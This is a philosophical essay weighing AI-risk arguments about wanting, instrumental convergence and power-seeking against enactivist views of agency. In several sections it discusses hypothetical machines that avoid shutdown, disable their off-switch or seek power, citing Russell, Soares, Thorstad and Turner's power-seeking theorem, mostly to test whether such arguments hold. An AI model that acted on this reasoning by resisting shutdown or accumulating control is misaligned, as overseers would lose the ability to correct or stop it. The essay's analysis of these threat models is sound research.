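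That answer shows that the model understood the game, but understanding a target is different from pursuing it. Biologists know what natural selection favoured and still use contraception. The comparison with evolution also has a weakness, because nobody monitored what people wanted as they evolved and corrected it early, whereas developers can at least try to do this with a model. Soares's claim about the wrong target is therefore plausible but less secure than his claim about steering. The two claims are also independent, because a machine could keep steering towards exactly the result its user intended.

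### Can a system achieve Y without wanting Y?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, replied to Soares's post soon after it appeared. He argued that a system that is good at saying which action would produce the most X may not want X or anything else. One test is to ask it about Y instead. If it does equally well, it is probably using a general skill at working out which actions lead to which results. A travel agent, for example, can find the quickest way to Lisbon or Oslo without wanting to go to either.

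Christiano also objected that the post switched between two senses of "want". Even in 2023, a language model would suggest ways to reach a result if a user asked, and would adjust them when something got in the way. If this counts as wanting, people can change what the model wants by typing a different request. But arguments for catastrophe depend on people being unable to control or test for what an AI wants. Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things, and thought a system that earns high reward in many different contexts was particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it. But he connected this with competence in general and saw no compelling reason to single out long tasks.

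Soares's point about oversized plans does not answer this objection, because people can ask for the next action at every step. One participant in the discussion imagined an AI working on a six-month project. Every hour, a person reviews its work and rewards actions that look good for the project. This training seems more likely to produce an AI that aims at the reviewer's approval than one that aims at finishing the project, but the project might get finished anyway. The participant compared such an AI to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting him. Someone else replied that companies succeed this way because the people in them want things. Employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. This is true of companies, but it supports the first participant's point, because an employee can want his boss's approval without sharing the company's goals.

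A defender of Soares answered that a machine that wants whatever its instructions tell it to want still wants something. He agreed that such a machine might be very safe, but Soares had claimed only that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and his title did not mention hidden wants that nobody can control. The defender considered it a separate question whether people will be able to see and redirect what AI systems want, and he doubted this would be as easy once companies relied more on reinforcement learning.

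Specifying which system is supposed to do the wanting resolves much of this dispute. A simple program might repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step until a job is finished. The program and the model together return to the same target despite obstacles, so the combination has behavioural wanting, though the model itself may have no target that lasts from one request to the next. Soares therefore has a good case that success at long tasks requires behavioural wanting somewhere in the arrangement, and a system that is easy to redirect can still have it. Christiano is right that the case for catastrophe also requires a target that stays the same when people try to change it. The demands of long tasks alone do not explain why an AI would have such a target. An explanation would have to come from what training leaves inside the model.

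### Fortnow's objection

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow rejects any talk of computers wanting things. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on his blog Computational Complexity about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he describes a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions while it reads its input and memory. He argues that such a device has no desires, though its behaviour can be too complex for anyone to understand. Rice's theorem, for example, establishes that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its output will have some interesting property. Fortnow warns that failing to understand a program is not evidence that it has desires. He attributes an AI's apparent pursuit of goals to its training, and complains that reasoning about it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

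Several of his readers asked whether brains do anything different in kind. If neurons also follow physical rules and people still have desires, following rules does not rule out desires. One reader used Rice's theorem to argue against him. If nobody can predict a program by studying its code, people may have to predict it by asking what it seems to want, as Dennett recommends.

Soares can accept most of what Fortnow says about the machine, because behavioural wanting is a matter of what a system does. The fact that the goal-like behaviour comes from training is not an objection either, since Soares argues that training produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between where a program came from and what it steers towards, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion, but it was the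 program that searched through possible moves and steered the board towards winning positions.

Fortnow's complaint is stronger against later chapters of the book, where he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat a superintelligent AI as acting in its own self-interest. The definition of behavioural wanting does not include self-interest, so they need a further argument for it.

### What a competent agent must know

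The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under four main assumptions, an agent cannot succeed at a wide range of long tasks without such a model.

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state never changes.
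- From every state, some sequence of actions can lead to every other state.
- The agent always sees which state it is in.
- The agent always chooses the same action when it has the same goal and the same history.

The goals are sequences of smaller goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal may also offer alternative sequences, any of which will do. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of smaller goals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ must have, for every goal up to depth *n*, a chance of success at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

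Write P for the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ for an estimate of P that an observer works out from the agent's choices alone. The theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a door that opens on 80% of pushes and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, the right-hand side is √(0.32/90), or about 0.06, so the estimate must lie between 0.74 and 0.86. If the failure rate rises to 0.5, the possible error grows only to 0.08. As *n* increases, the bound shrinks towards zero for any failure rate below 1, so even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must have an accurate model.

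To obtain the estimate, the observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals that amount to bets. The agent has to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. It succeeds if it starts by stepping left and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it starts by stepping right and the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is about 68%, so a perfect agent steps right. When *r* is 8, the chance of at most eight openings is about 62%, so it steps left. From this switch at 8 out of 10, the observer can infer that the door opens roughly 80% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact. By repeating this for every action in every state, the observer can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's first moves alone.

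The length of the tasks is essential. An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that we can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. This fits Soares's emphasis on long tasks.

They also tried a version of their method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

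But the theorem cannot show that competence requires agency, because it assumes a kind of agency. Richens and colleagues begin with a "goal-conditioned agent", a system that receives a goal and chooses actions that make success likely. They prove that if such a system is competent enough, its choices contain a world-model. Having a world-model does not require agency either, since a program that only answered questions about what would happen could contain an excellent one and pursue no goal. Some researchers have proposed building such programs as a safer alternative to agents.

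Richens and colleagues say the theorem establishes that the model exists but leaves open whether the agent plans with it, so it supports only half of the picture of a driver with a map. The agent it describes is also as easy to redirect as Christiano's system, because the observer tests it by giving it one goal after another. Nothing in the proof suggests that the agent would resist a change of goal.

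### Models in pieces

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully see, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Oddly, this means that the agent's choices would reveal the probabilities even if every state looked the same to it.

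Cifuentes explains that the agent in the proof has to think only once, to work out which side of the bet is more likely to win and choose the matching opening move. After that it can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually come back to the door. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true states, an agent that could see nothing could do as well as possible without knowing the world. Penalizing slowness might also make the result false. Success at the goals used in the proof therefore requires knowledge of the odds but hardly any of the persistent steering that Soares has in mind.

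*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any realistic agent meets the theorem's standard of competence. It proves that for any failure rate short of total failure, an imperfect agent that responds only to its current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This does not contradict the original theorem, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth, but it makes a guarantee over all goals a poor description of real systems.

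They therefore test an agent on one small part of the environment at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on what one action does in one state, its choices must reflect the true probability there, with an error of at most:

(1/(2(n + 1))) × (1/(1 − 2δ)) + (δ/(1 − 2δ)) × P(1 − P)

This bound requires a failure rate below one half, and it is much tighter when the rate is small. In one comparison at depth 100, it allowed an error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the earlier bound. Where the agent has not passed the test, its behaviour does not guarantee this accuracy. Lu and colleagues show that in those cases one can invent a false model of the world in which the agent's failures would count as competent, much as Shah could invent a utility function for his twitching robot.

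They illustrated this with a maze of 625 cells, using an agent that planned its routes on an incomplete map. When they put a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, it fetched the key and unlocked the door by nearly the shortest route. When they put a pen and some paper where it had failed the test, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The method is limited in practice because the tester must already know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them.

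A capable agent may therefore understand the parts of its environment that its success depends on and be badly wrong about the rest. These results also all concern what Savage called small worlds, where someone has already listed the states and the possible actions. They do not explain how a system finds out what is relevant in a large world, where no such list exists.

### Instrumental convergence

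The argument so far predicts systems that steer towards outcomes, perhaps including some that nobody intended. To conclude that such systems would resist people, AI-risk theorists add instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals. Omohundro and Bostrom are its best-known advocates, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The usual examples of such means are survival, resources, information and keeping one's options open. Russell illustrates the case for survival with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot with a different goal, such as making paperclips, has the same reason to stay in operation.

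Thorstad uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument for catastrophe to show where it depends on this claim. Carlsmith argues that people will become able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to use, and that some agents with unintended goals will seek power over people until humanity permanently loses control of its future. Instrumental convergence supports the claim that agents with the intended goals are harder to build, because useful goals that would not make power valuable are hard to find. It also supports the claim that some agents will seek power. But it does not support the assumption that competent systems have goals in the first place, which requires Soares's argument or something like it.

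Thorstad also argues that even if power would help agents with many different goals, it does not follow that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The case for catastrophe requires the even stronger prediction that many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Other researchers have tried to prove theorems about power-seeking, partly because informal arguments had not convinced critics.

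The same gap appears in the argument that machines will avoid being switched off, which Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lays out in steps. Surviving improves a machine's chance of achieving many goals in many situations. Machines with those goals will therefore probably try to survive, and so will probably avoid shutdown. But a machine may have several goals, and the argument holds only if survival serves all of them taken together. A machine that also cared about people's wishes might let them switch it off. If its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, it might have further reasons to stop, since a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals it could have.

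Byrnes made a related point about Soares's post, arguing that a machine, like a person, could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that a strong enough wish to act with integrity would win when the two conflicted. Soares writes that to a machine with the wrong targets, a person who tries to shut it down is "just another wrench". This assumes that the machine wants nothing that would count against removing the person. Soares's claim about tangled targets does not establish that, because the things that went with good results in training could include honesty or a habit of stopping when people ask.

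## Do the two sides mean the same thing by competence and by agency?

Soares argues that success at long tasks requires wanting, and Jaeger argues that general intelligence requires agency. Their arguments don't support a common conclusion, because they concern different kinds of success and different kinds of agent. Both sides also use definitions of intelligence that already include some agency, which makes the link between intelligence and agency seem stronger than it is.

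### Jaeger's seven marks

Jaeger takes his definition of general intelligence from a list that Herbert Roitblat published in 2020. A generally intelligent system must be capable of at least:

1. reasoning, especially drawing inferences
2. solving problems
3. learning
4. using common-sense knowledge
5. defining and adjusting its goals autonomously
6. dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
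7. creating new representations of what it has learned

Jaeger thinks only the first three can be formalized, and learning only in part. In his view, AI researchers work exclusively on those three, and their methods cannot deal with the other four.

The fifth mark makes Jaeger's conclusion partly true by definition, but it can also be read more weakly, as setting smaller goals in pursuit of a given one. A caterer who has to feed two hundred wedding guests sets herself dozens of smaller goals, such as finding a second oven, and drops them when circumstances change. Any system that handles open-ended tasks must do something similar. Jaeger also requires goals that nobody else supplied, but competence requires only the weaker kind of goal-setting.

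His claim that no algorithm can manage common sense, ambiguity or new representations is still substantial without the fifth mark. It rests partly on his view that algorithms are confined to small worlds. He adds that common sense belongs to the life of a social organism, and that a purely formal system contains no double meanings.

People can test these abilities, and some of the results are awkward for Jaeger. Barandiaran and Almendros report that researchers have declared the Winograd schema challenge obsolete. This common-sense test used sentences much like Haugeland's about the wet raincoat. They also cite work in which language models explained jokes, including funny images, though with notable limitations. A program that explains a pun has handled a double meaning well enough for the task. Jaeger can call this mimicry, but under a neutral definition of competence, mimicry that succeeds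 at a task still counts. His claim then becomes a prediction that programs will fail at certain tasks, which new tests could refute.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter's definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", includes both an agent and its goals. They distilled it from more than seventy earlier definitions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) connects it with AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter described in 2000, which aims to maximise the total reward it expects to receive from its environment. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the definition into a formula:

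Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An expected reward of 0.8 adds 0.8/2³ = 0.1 to the agent's score if the environment has a three-bit description, but only 0.8/2⁵ = 0.025 if the description is five bits long.

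The agent in this formula can be almost anything that takes in information and responds. A program that only answers questions would qualify, if the environment rewarded it for correct answers. The reward comes from the environment, so the agent needs no aim of its own. Legg and Hutter assume an agent from the start, but they define it so broadly that a high score would not show that a machine had lasting goals, let alone that it would resist people.

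*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defends mentioning goals in its definition of intelligence by arguing that without any objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. That seems right, but the objective can belong to someone other than the agent. For example, a person who wants a letter translated supplies the objective, and the translation program's skill can be observed in the result.

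One of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected equates intelligence with "doing well at a broad range of tasks", which is close to general competence and mentions neither agents nor goals. To get from this neutral definition to a claim about agency, someone has to show that certain tasks require it. The AI-risk side must then rely on Soares's argument about unexpected obstacles, which tries to show this for long tasks in a surprising world. The argument is much weaker for short tasks such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray.

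Legg and Hutter also leave out limits on time and computation, and call the addition of such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". The AI researcher Pei Wang, whose definition they quote, by contrast treats working with insufficient knowledge and resources as part of intelligence. An agent with unlimited computation could examine every consequence of every action, as Dennett's robots tried to do, and would never face the relevance problem. The enactivist argument, however, starts from a creature that has to act before it could finish such a search. Every real machine has to do the same, so an account of how competence is possible must include these limits, even if a measure of competence can leave them out.

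*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that calling behaviour intelligent is partly a way of approving of it, so every definition of intelligence reflects a view of what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives other kinds of work less weight. Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must make coffee in an ordinary American home, excludes anything without a body. But a definition that reflects somebody's values can still leave the question of agency open. The paper mentions a reason to do so in a footnote: whether a machine needs human-like processes to achieve human-like results is an empirical question, and it is bad practice to settle such questions by definition.

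### Who finds the problem?

Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* identifies a deeper difference. Legg and Hutter, Bostrom and Russell all define intelligence roughly as solving problems or achieving goals, and so take the problem as given, whereas enactivists count finding the problem as part of cognition. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) makes a related criticism of this kind of definition by asking how an intelligent agent becomes an individual.

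Cannon, who later proposes making AI more like human beings, illustrates the difference with a machine told to solve climate change. It might conclude that the best method is to get rid of the human race. That would solve the problem as stated but not the one people had in mind.

Finding the problem, though, can mean either working out what is wrong or choosing which ends to pursue. The woman whose elderly father keeps falling already knows that she wants him safe, but she has to find out whether the stairs or his medicines are causing the falls. A consultant could do that for her. Deciding whether his safety should come before his wish to live alone is a different task, because it means choosing between ends. General competence plainly includes working out what is wrong, since open-ended tasks rarely arrive as well-defined problems, but it is much less clear that it includes choosing the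 ends.

Legg and Hutter's measure covers more of this than Cannon suggests when criticizing it. Their agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so to earn much reward it has to discover what the environment rewards and what stands in the way. The measure omits the ability to question whether the reward is worth having. The climate machine might lack that ability. Or it might have misunderstood what people were asking for, which would be a failure of competence by either side's definition.

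### Does the case for AI risk use two senses of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this difference into a charge against AI-risk theorists. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses a risk to the existence of humanity.

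The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they think the first is true of general intelligence, meaning the human kind but more of it, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to a given end. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with far more general intelligence than people should be able to do so too. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could not, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would escape human control.

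Müller and Cannon point out that game-playing programs already surpass every human player and endanger nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's imaginary chess machine becomes dangerous because it realises that its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology affect its chances, which requires it to consider things outside the game. They ask why a machine that can do this would not also ask whether winning at chess is worth so much.

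Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. AI-risk theorists expect it to think of robbing a bank so that it can bribe its opponent. They do not expect it to think that winning by superior play would be more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary.

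In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals. But suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips that would result, so it will nearly always keep its present goal.

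Häggström describes an exception, in which a machine that aims to maximize paperclips gives up that goal. A stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine works out that switching will lead to more paperclips, so it switches. It can therefore change its goal, but usually has no reason to.

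He answers the AlphaGo example similarly. The program can consider the statement that killing everyone would have negative utility. If "utility" means Go games won, and killing everyone would not make it lose any games, the statement is false. More intelligence would make the program less likely to believe it, just as more intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

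One of Müller and Cannon's examples supports Häggström. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war. She has the flexibility that Müller and Cannon associate with general intelligence, yet she uses all of it to win the war. A machine could likewise consider things far outside the game of chess without ever questioning its goal of winning.

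The weak point in Häggström's reply is his assumption that the machine has a definite, stable final goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a superintelligent machine could not recognise that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that if it switched goals for that reason, paperclips had never really been its goal. He now concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it presupposes that stable final goals are possible. He also accepts that his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would feel bound to act on. He doubts this, and thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

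The charge that "intelligence" is used in two senses therefore does not defeat the case for AI risk. A theorist can use the word throughout to mean a very broad skill at finding ways to reach a goal, including the skill of noticing when the problem has changed. But the theorist then needs a separate reason to expect a fixed final goal. People are the clearest example of general competence, and Häggström remarks in passing that it is open to debate whether they have final goals at all. If they don't, general competence doesn't require one.

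### Four cases

The two sides differ even more over agency. Yudkowsky and Soares judge it by how reliably a system steers towards an outcome, while Barandiaran and colleagues use three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Applying both sets of criteria to the same four cases gives the following results.

| Case | Behavioural wanting | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Autonomous agent? |
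|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very weak | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Strong, but only within chess | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Language-model agent with tools | Often strong, for the length of a task | No | Partly | No | No |

The simplest thermostat contains two thin strips of different metals, welded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the pair bends, and when it bends far enough it trips a switch. Yudkowsky and Soares count this device as one of the simplest things with "wantlike" behaviour, even though nothing in it represents the temperature as a number.

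The thermostat fails the enactivist conditions more completely. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents because their parts hold together and the whole does something an observer finds useful. Following Jonas, they distinguish an identity that people grant to a thing from one that the thing has for itself. A thermostat has only the first kind, and its target temperature comes from the householder. Its interactional asymmetry is more debatable, since it does change the room. But Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent act as a whole and not be driven by a local mechanism inside it, and the thermostat's behaviour is driven by its bending strip.

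Enactivists regard the bacterium as a model agent because its metabolism maintains it, gives it norms and powers its movement. Yudkowsky and Soares would place it only a little above the thermostat. They describe cells as full of thermostat-like processes that exist because they kept the organism's ancestors alive. In a new environment, the same processes can kill the organism without anything in the cell detecting the harm.

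The chess program gets the opposite verdicts, since it is very good at winning but has no stake in the result. It is also hard to say whether the individual is the program, the running copy or the computer. Its asymmetry is doubtful because it waits for a person to start the game and for the opponent to move, although its own calculations determine its replies.

An example from Calderonio shows that the two sides can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about agency. He imagines an automated car factory that starts when somebody presses a button. One day the robots find that a part is missing, so they redesign the car and make a substitute from other parts. By Soares's standard this is good evidence of wanting, since the robots found another route to much the same result. Calderonio denies that they decided anything, because they were running a program that was adaptable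 from the beginning and that a person had started. Whether the robots would get round the next obstacle depends on how adaptable the program is, not on who pressed the button.

### The language-model agent

Barandiaran and Almendros closely examine the most important case, the language-model agent. They begin with the model alone, which responds to a prompt and keeps no trace of what it has processed except the text it feeds back into itself. They compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

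Barandiaran and Almendros find that the individuality condition fails even when developers add memory, planning and tools. People build and maintain the system, and its own activity does nothing to keep it in existence. It isn't even obvious what counts as the system. It could be the text in progress or the network that transforms the text, while the hardware underneath would work just as well if it ran some other computation or none.

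The system fails the normativity condition because it is not precarious and its standards come from elsewhere. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in ChatGPT, which can often identify its own mistakes when a user asks but does not notice them unprompted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the condition does not measure how well a system corrects itself. They note that developers now often build planning and self-checking into reasoning models. But even a model that caught every mistake unprompted would fail the condition, since its standards would still come from training and it would have nothing to lose by falling short.

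A language model partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros picture the model, once prompted, as rolling downhill to the next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so a model with memory and tools can influence its own later steps. It can write a plan, run a command, read the error message and change the plan. Soares would count this as behavioural wanting, at least while the task lasts. The two sides come closest here, because both ask how far the system directs what happens next.

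Barandiaran and Almendros describe such systems without calling them agents. They say that a machine carries out operations, which an observer can interpret as leading to an end, while a person performs actions, whose ends are her own. They use "task" for anything we can describe both ways, such as summarising an article. A machine and a person can therefore be good at the same task even though only the person acts.

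They call the machine's work "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded", but not purposeful. It is purpose-structured because the training text records people pursuing purposes. A recipe lists its steps in a certain order because cooks wanted the dish to turn out well, and a model that has learned from many recipes can reproduce that order without caring how the dish turns out. Training on written-out reasoning extends the same structure to longer procedures. The work is purpose-bounded because later training keeps the output within limits that people can recognise as sensible. They think the machine lacks any concern for whether the goal is reached.

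The philosopher Luciano Floridi described these systems as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse this and call them "(collective) intelligence without agency", because their abilities come from the writing of very many people. This description separates competence from agency while keeping the enactivist definition of agency that Jaeger relies on.

The separation is incomplete, because Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether a system can complete multi-step tasks efficiently without genuine agency. A user can ignore a wrong answer in a conversation, but errors accumulate when nobody is watching. Their example is a system with 98% accuracy that ends up putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. If each step had a 98% chance of success and nothing corrected the failures, a fifty-step task would succeed only about 36% of the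 time. Some process has to detect and repair the failures, and in people, concern for the result helps with this.

Barandiaran and Almendros think that developers make up for the lack of purpose with redundancy. Their systems generate many plans in parallel, evaluate them repeatedly and reason at great length, which takes a lot of computation. If that explanation is right, a machine without purposes of its own can still do the work, but it needs more computation. Autonomous agency would then reduce the computation that competence requires, and enactivists would need a further argument to show that competence is impossible without it.

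## What happens when the two arguments are joined?

Enactivists and AI-risk theorists have different kinds of agent in mind, but one machine could be both if it had to keep itself going, as a bacterium does, and was also good at reaching distant outcomes. In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose research towards such machines. They argue that an agent that can die will try to maintain itself, that it can do this best by gaining control over its future, and that it may then come to care for others. They draw on Heidegger and Di Paolo, but also on reinforcement learning and *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper by MIRI researchers.

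### From mortality to control

The derivation starts from two conditions that take their names from Heidegger. An agent has "being-in-the-world" if its sensors, its means of acting and its policy for choosing actions are all parts of its environment, so that events there can change them. A chess program hardly meets this condition, since no move on the board can damage it. A robot whose camera can get scratched comes closer, and animals meet it fully. For example, a drug can make a person hallucinate, altering the model of the world she relies on.

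An agent has "being-towards-death" if, unless it spends energy to avoid it, it will drift into a terminal state, where nothing it does makes any difference. Christov-Moore and colleagues mean an end with no restart, unlike the death of a video game character, after which the program usually starts another round. They distinguish events by how hard they are to undo. Putting the lid back on a jar takes a moment, mending a smashed jar takes a great deal of work, and no amount of work reverses a death. Being-towards-death is much the same condition that enactivists call precariousness.

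According to Christov-Moore and colleagues, an agent in this condition has a basic drive to keep itself within safe limits. Its future needs are uncertain, so its best long-term strategy is to gain as much control as it can over whatever affects its survival. They call this strategy "will-to-power", after Nietzsche, and measure that control with a quantity called empowerment.

### Measuring control in bits

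Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. Daniel Polani, who later worked with Christov-Moore, introduced it with two colleagues in 2005. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives the quantity behind it as:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

A is the agent's action and S is the resulting state. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the state before learning the action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The agent's influence is the difference, H(S) − H(S|A).

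Suppose a robot at a crossroads has four actions that lead to four different places, and it is equally likely to choose any of them. The uncertainty about where it will end up, H(S), is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so I(S; A) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the road is so icy that the robot slides to a random one of the four places whatever it tries, knowing the action removes none of the uncertainty, so I(S; A) = 2 − 2 = 0 bits. I(S; A) is also 0 bits for a dead robot, because every action leaves it dead and there is no uncertainty to remove.

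In full, empowerment is the highest value of I(S; A) that any way of choosing actions could produce. Suppose two of the four roads lead to the same place. A robot that takes each road equally often gets 1.5 bits, but one that visits each of the three places equally often gets log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and this higher figure is its empowerment. When every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The same calculation works for longer sequences of actions. On an open grid, a robot that can move one square up, down, left or right has 16 possible pairs of moves, but these lead to only 9 squares, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, stresses that it concerns what an agent could do, so the agent does not have to try all the roads.

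### Does the derivation work?

The first difficulty is that being able to die does not give a machine a drive to stay alive. A vacuum cleaner can wear out, but it does nothing to prevent this. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat the drive to persist as fundamental, and point to evolution as evidence that mortality leads to the pursuit of control. But evolution produced that drive in animals because those without it left fewer descendants. A machine would need either a similar process of selection or an engineer to program the drive. If an engineer programmed it, Froese and Ziemke would deny that it was the machine's own.

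The step from survival to empowerment is unreliable. Christov-Moore and colleagues reason that since a dead agent has no empowerment, more empowerment should on average mean a better chance of survival. Suppose a robot at the edge of a cliff has four actions, three leading to different safe places and one to the bottom of the cliff. Those four different results give it 2 bits of empowerment. A little further inland, its four actions lead only to the three safe places, so it has 1.58 bits. A robot that looked one step ahead and maximised empowerment would therefore prefer the edge. Looking further ahead helps, because a fall rules out everything the robot could have done later. Christov-Moore and colleagues agree that the time horizon matters, and give the example of sleep, which reduces an animal's control for some hours but protects it in the long run.

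Empowerment also counts influence over things that do not matter. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a person's ability to attain her goals guarantees her a certain amount of empowerment. If she can reliably get whichever of four distinct outcomes she wants, she must have at least 2 bits. But empowerment does not guarantee that she can attain her goals. For example, one hospital bed might have four buttons, which bring food, water, a blanket and a nurse, while another has ten switches for ten coloured lamps. The buttons give the patient 2 bits. The lamps have 1,024 possible settings, which give her 10 bits, so a machine that maximised her empowerment would choose the bed with the lamps.

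A robot that sought empowerment to survive could make the same mistake, gaining control over lamps while its battery ran down. Christov-Moore and colleagues avoid this by specifying control over the "relevant" aspects of the environment. But the agent then has to know which aspects are relevant to its survival, which is the problem Dennett's robots could not solve. Because their derivation assumes that the agent can judge relevance, it cannot explain how the agent does so.

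They do offer another reason to think that vulnerability makes an agent more competent. A young child is easily harmed because so much of what happens to her changes her, but this also lets her learn. When an agent that monitors its own prospects predicts trouble for itself and can find no way out, the resulting stress is a useful sign that its model of the world or its way of acting needs revising. Christov-Moore and colleagues think that agents working unaided for hours or days in open-ended settings will probably need this kind of vulnerability.

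A persistent failure that an agent cannot explain away is a valuable signal, even if it does not concern the agent's own survival. When a delivery program's parcels keep coming back, the returns are just as good a reason to revise its map, although they do the program no harm.

### Two reasons to stay alive

AI-risk theorists explain survival as a means to other goals. Russell remarks that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In a passage that Cannon quotes, he says there is no need to build in self-preservation, because a sufficiently intelligent machine with almost any definite objective will have a reason to disable its off-switch. For Christov-Moore and colleagues, survival comes first, and an agent would look for coffee because it needed the energy.

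Some cases would distinguish the two. Suppose a second robot arrives that is certain to fetch the coffee just as well. If Russell's robot wants only the coffee to arrive, it no longer has a reason to avoid being switched off, but the mortal agent still does. If nobody gives either a task, Russell's robot has nothing to do, while the mortal agent still has to look after itself.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument for instrumental convergence into a theorem. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies do under most reward functions, and they define "most" by considering every way of shuffling a set of rewards among the states.

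Suppose a robot can turn left into a single room, or right into a corridor that leads to two rooms, and will stay for good in the room it picks. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The left-hand room gets the 3 in two of these, so turning left is best in those two cases and turning right in the other four. If turning left meant being shut down, and turning right led to 999 rooms with different rewards, being shut down would be best in only one case in a thousand.

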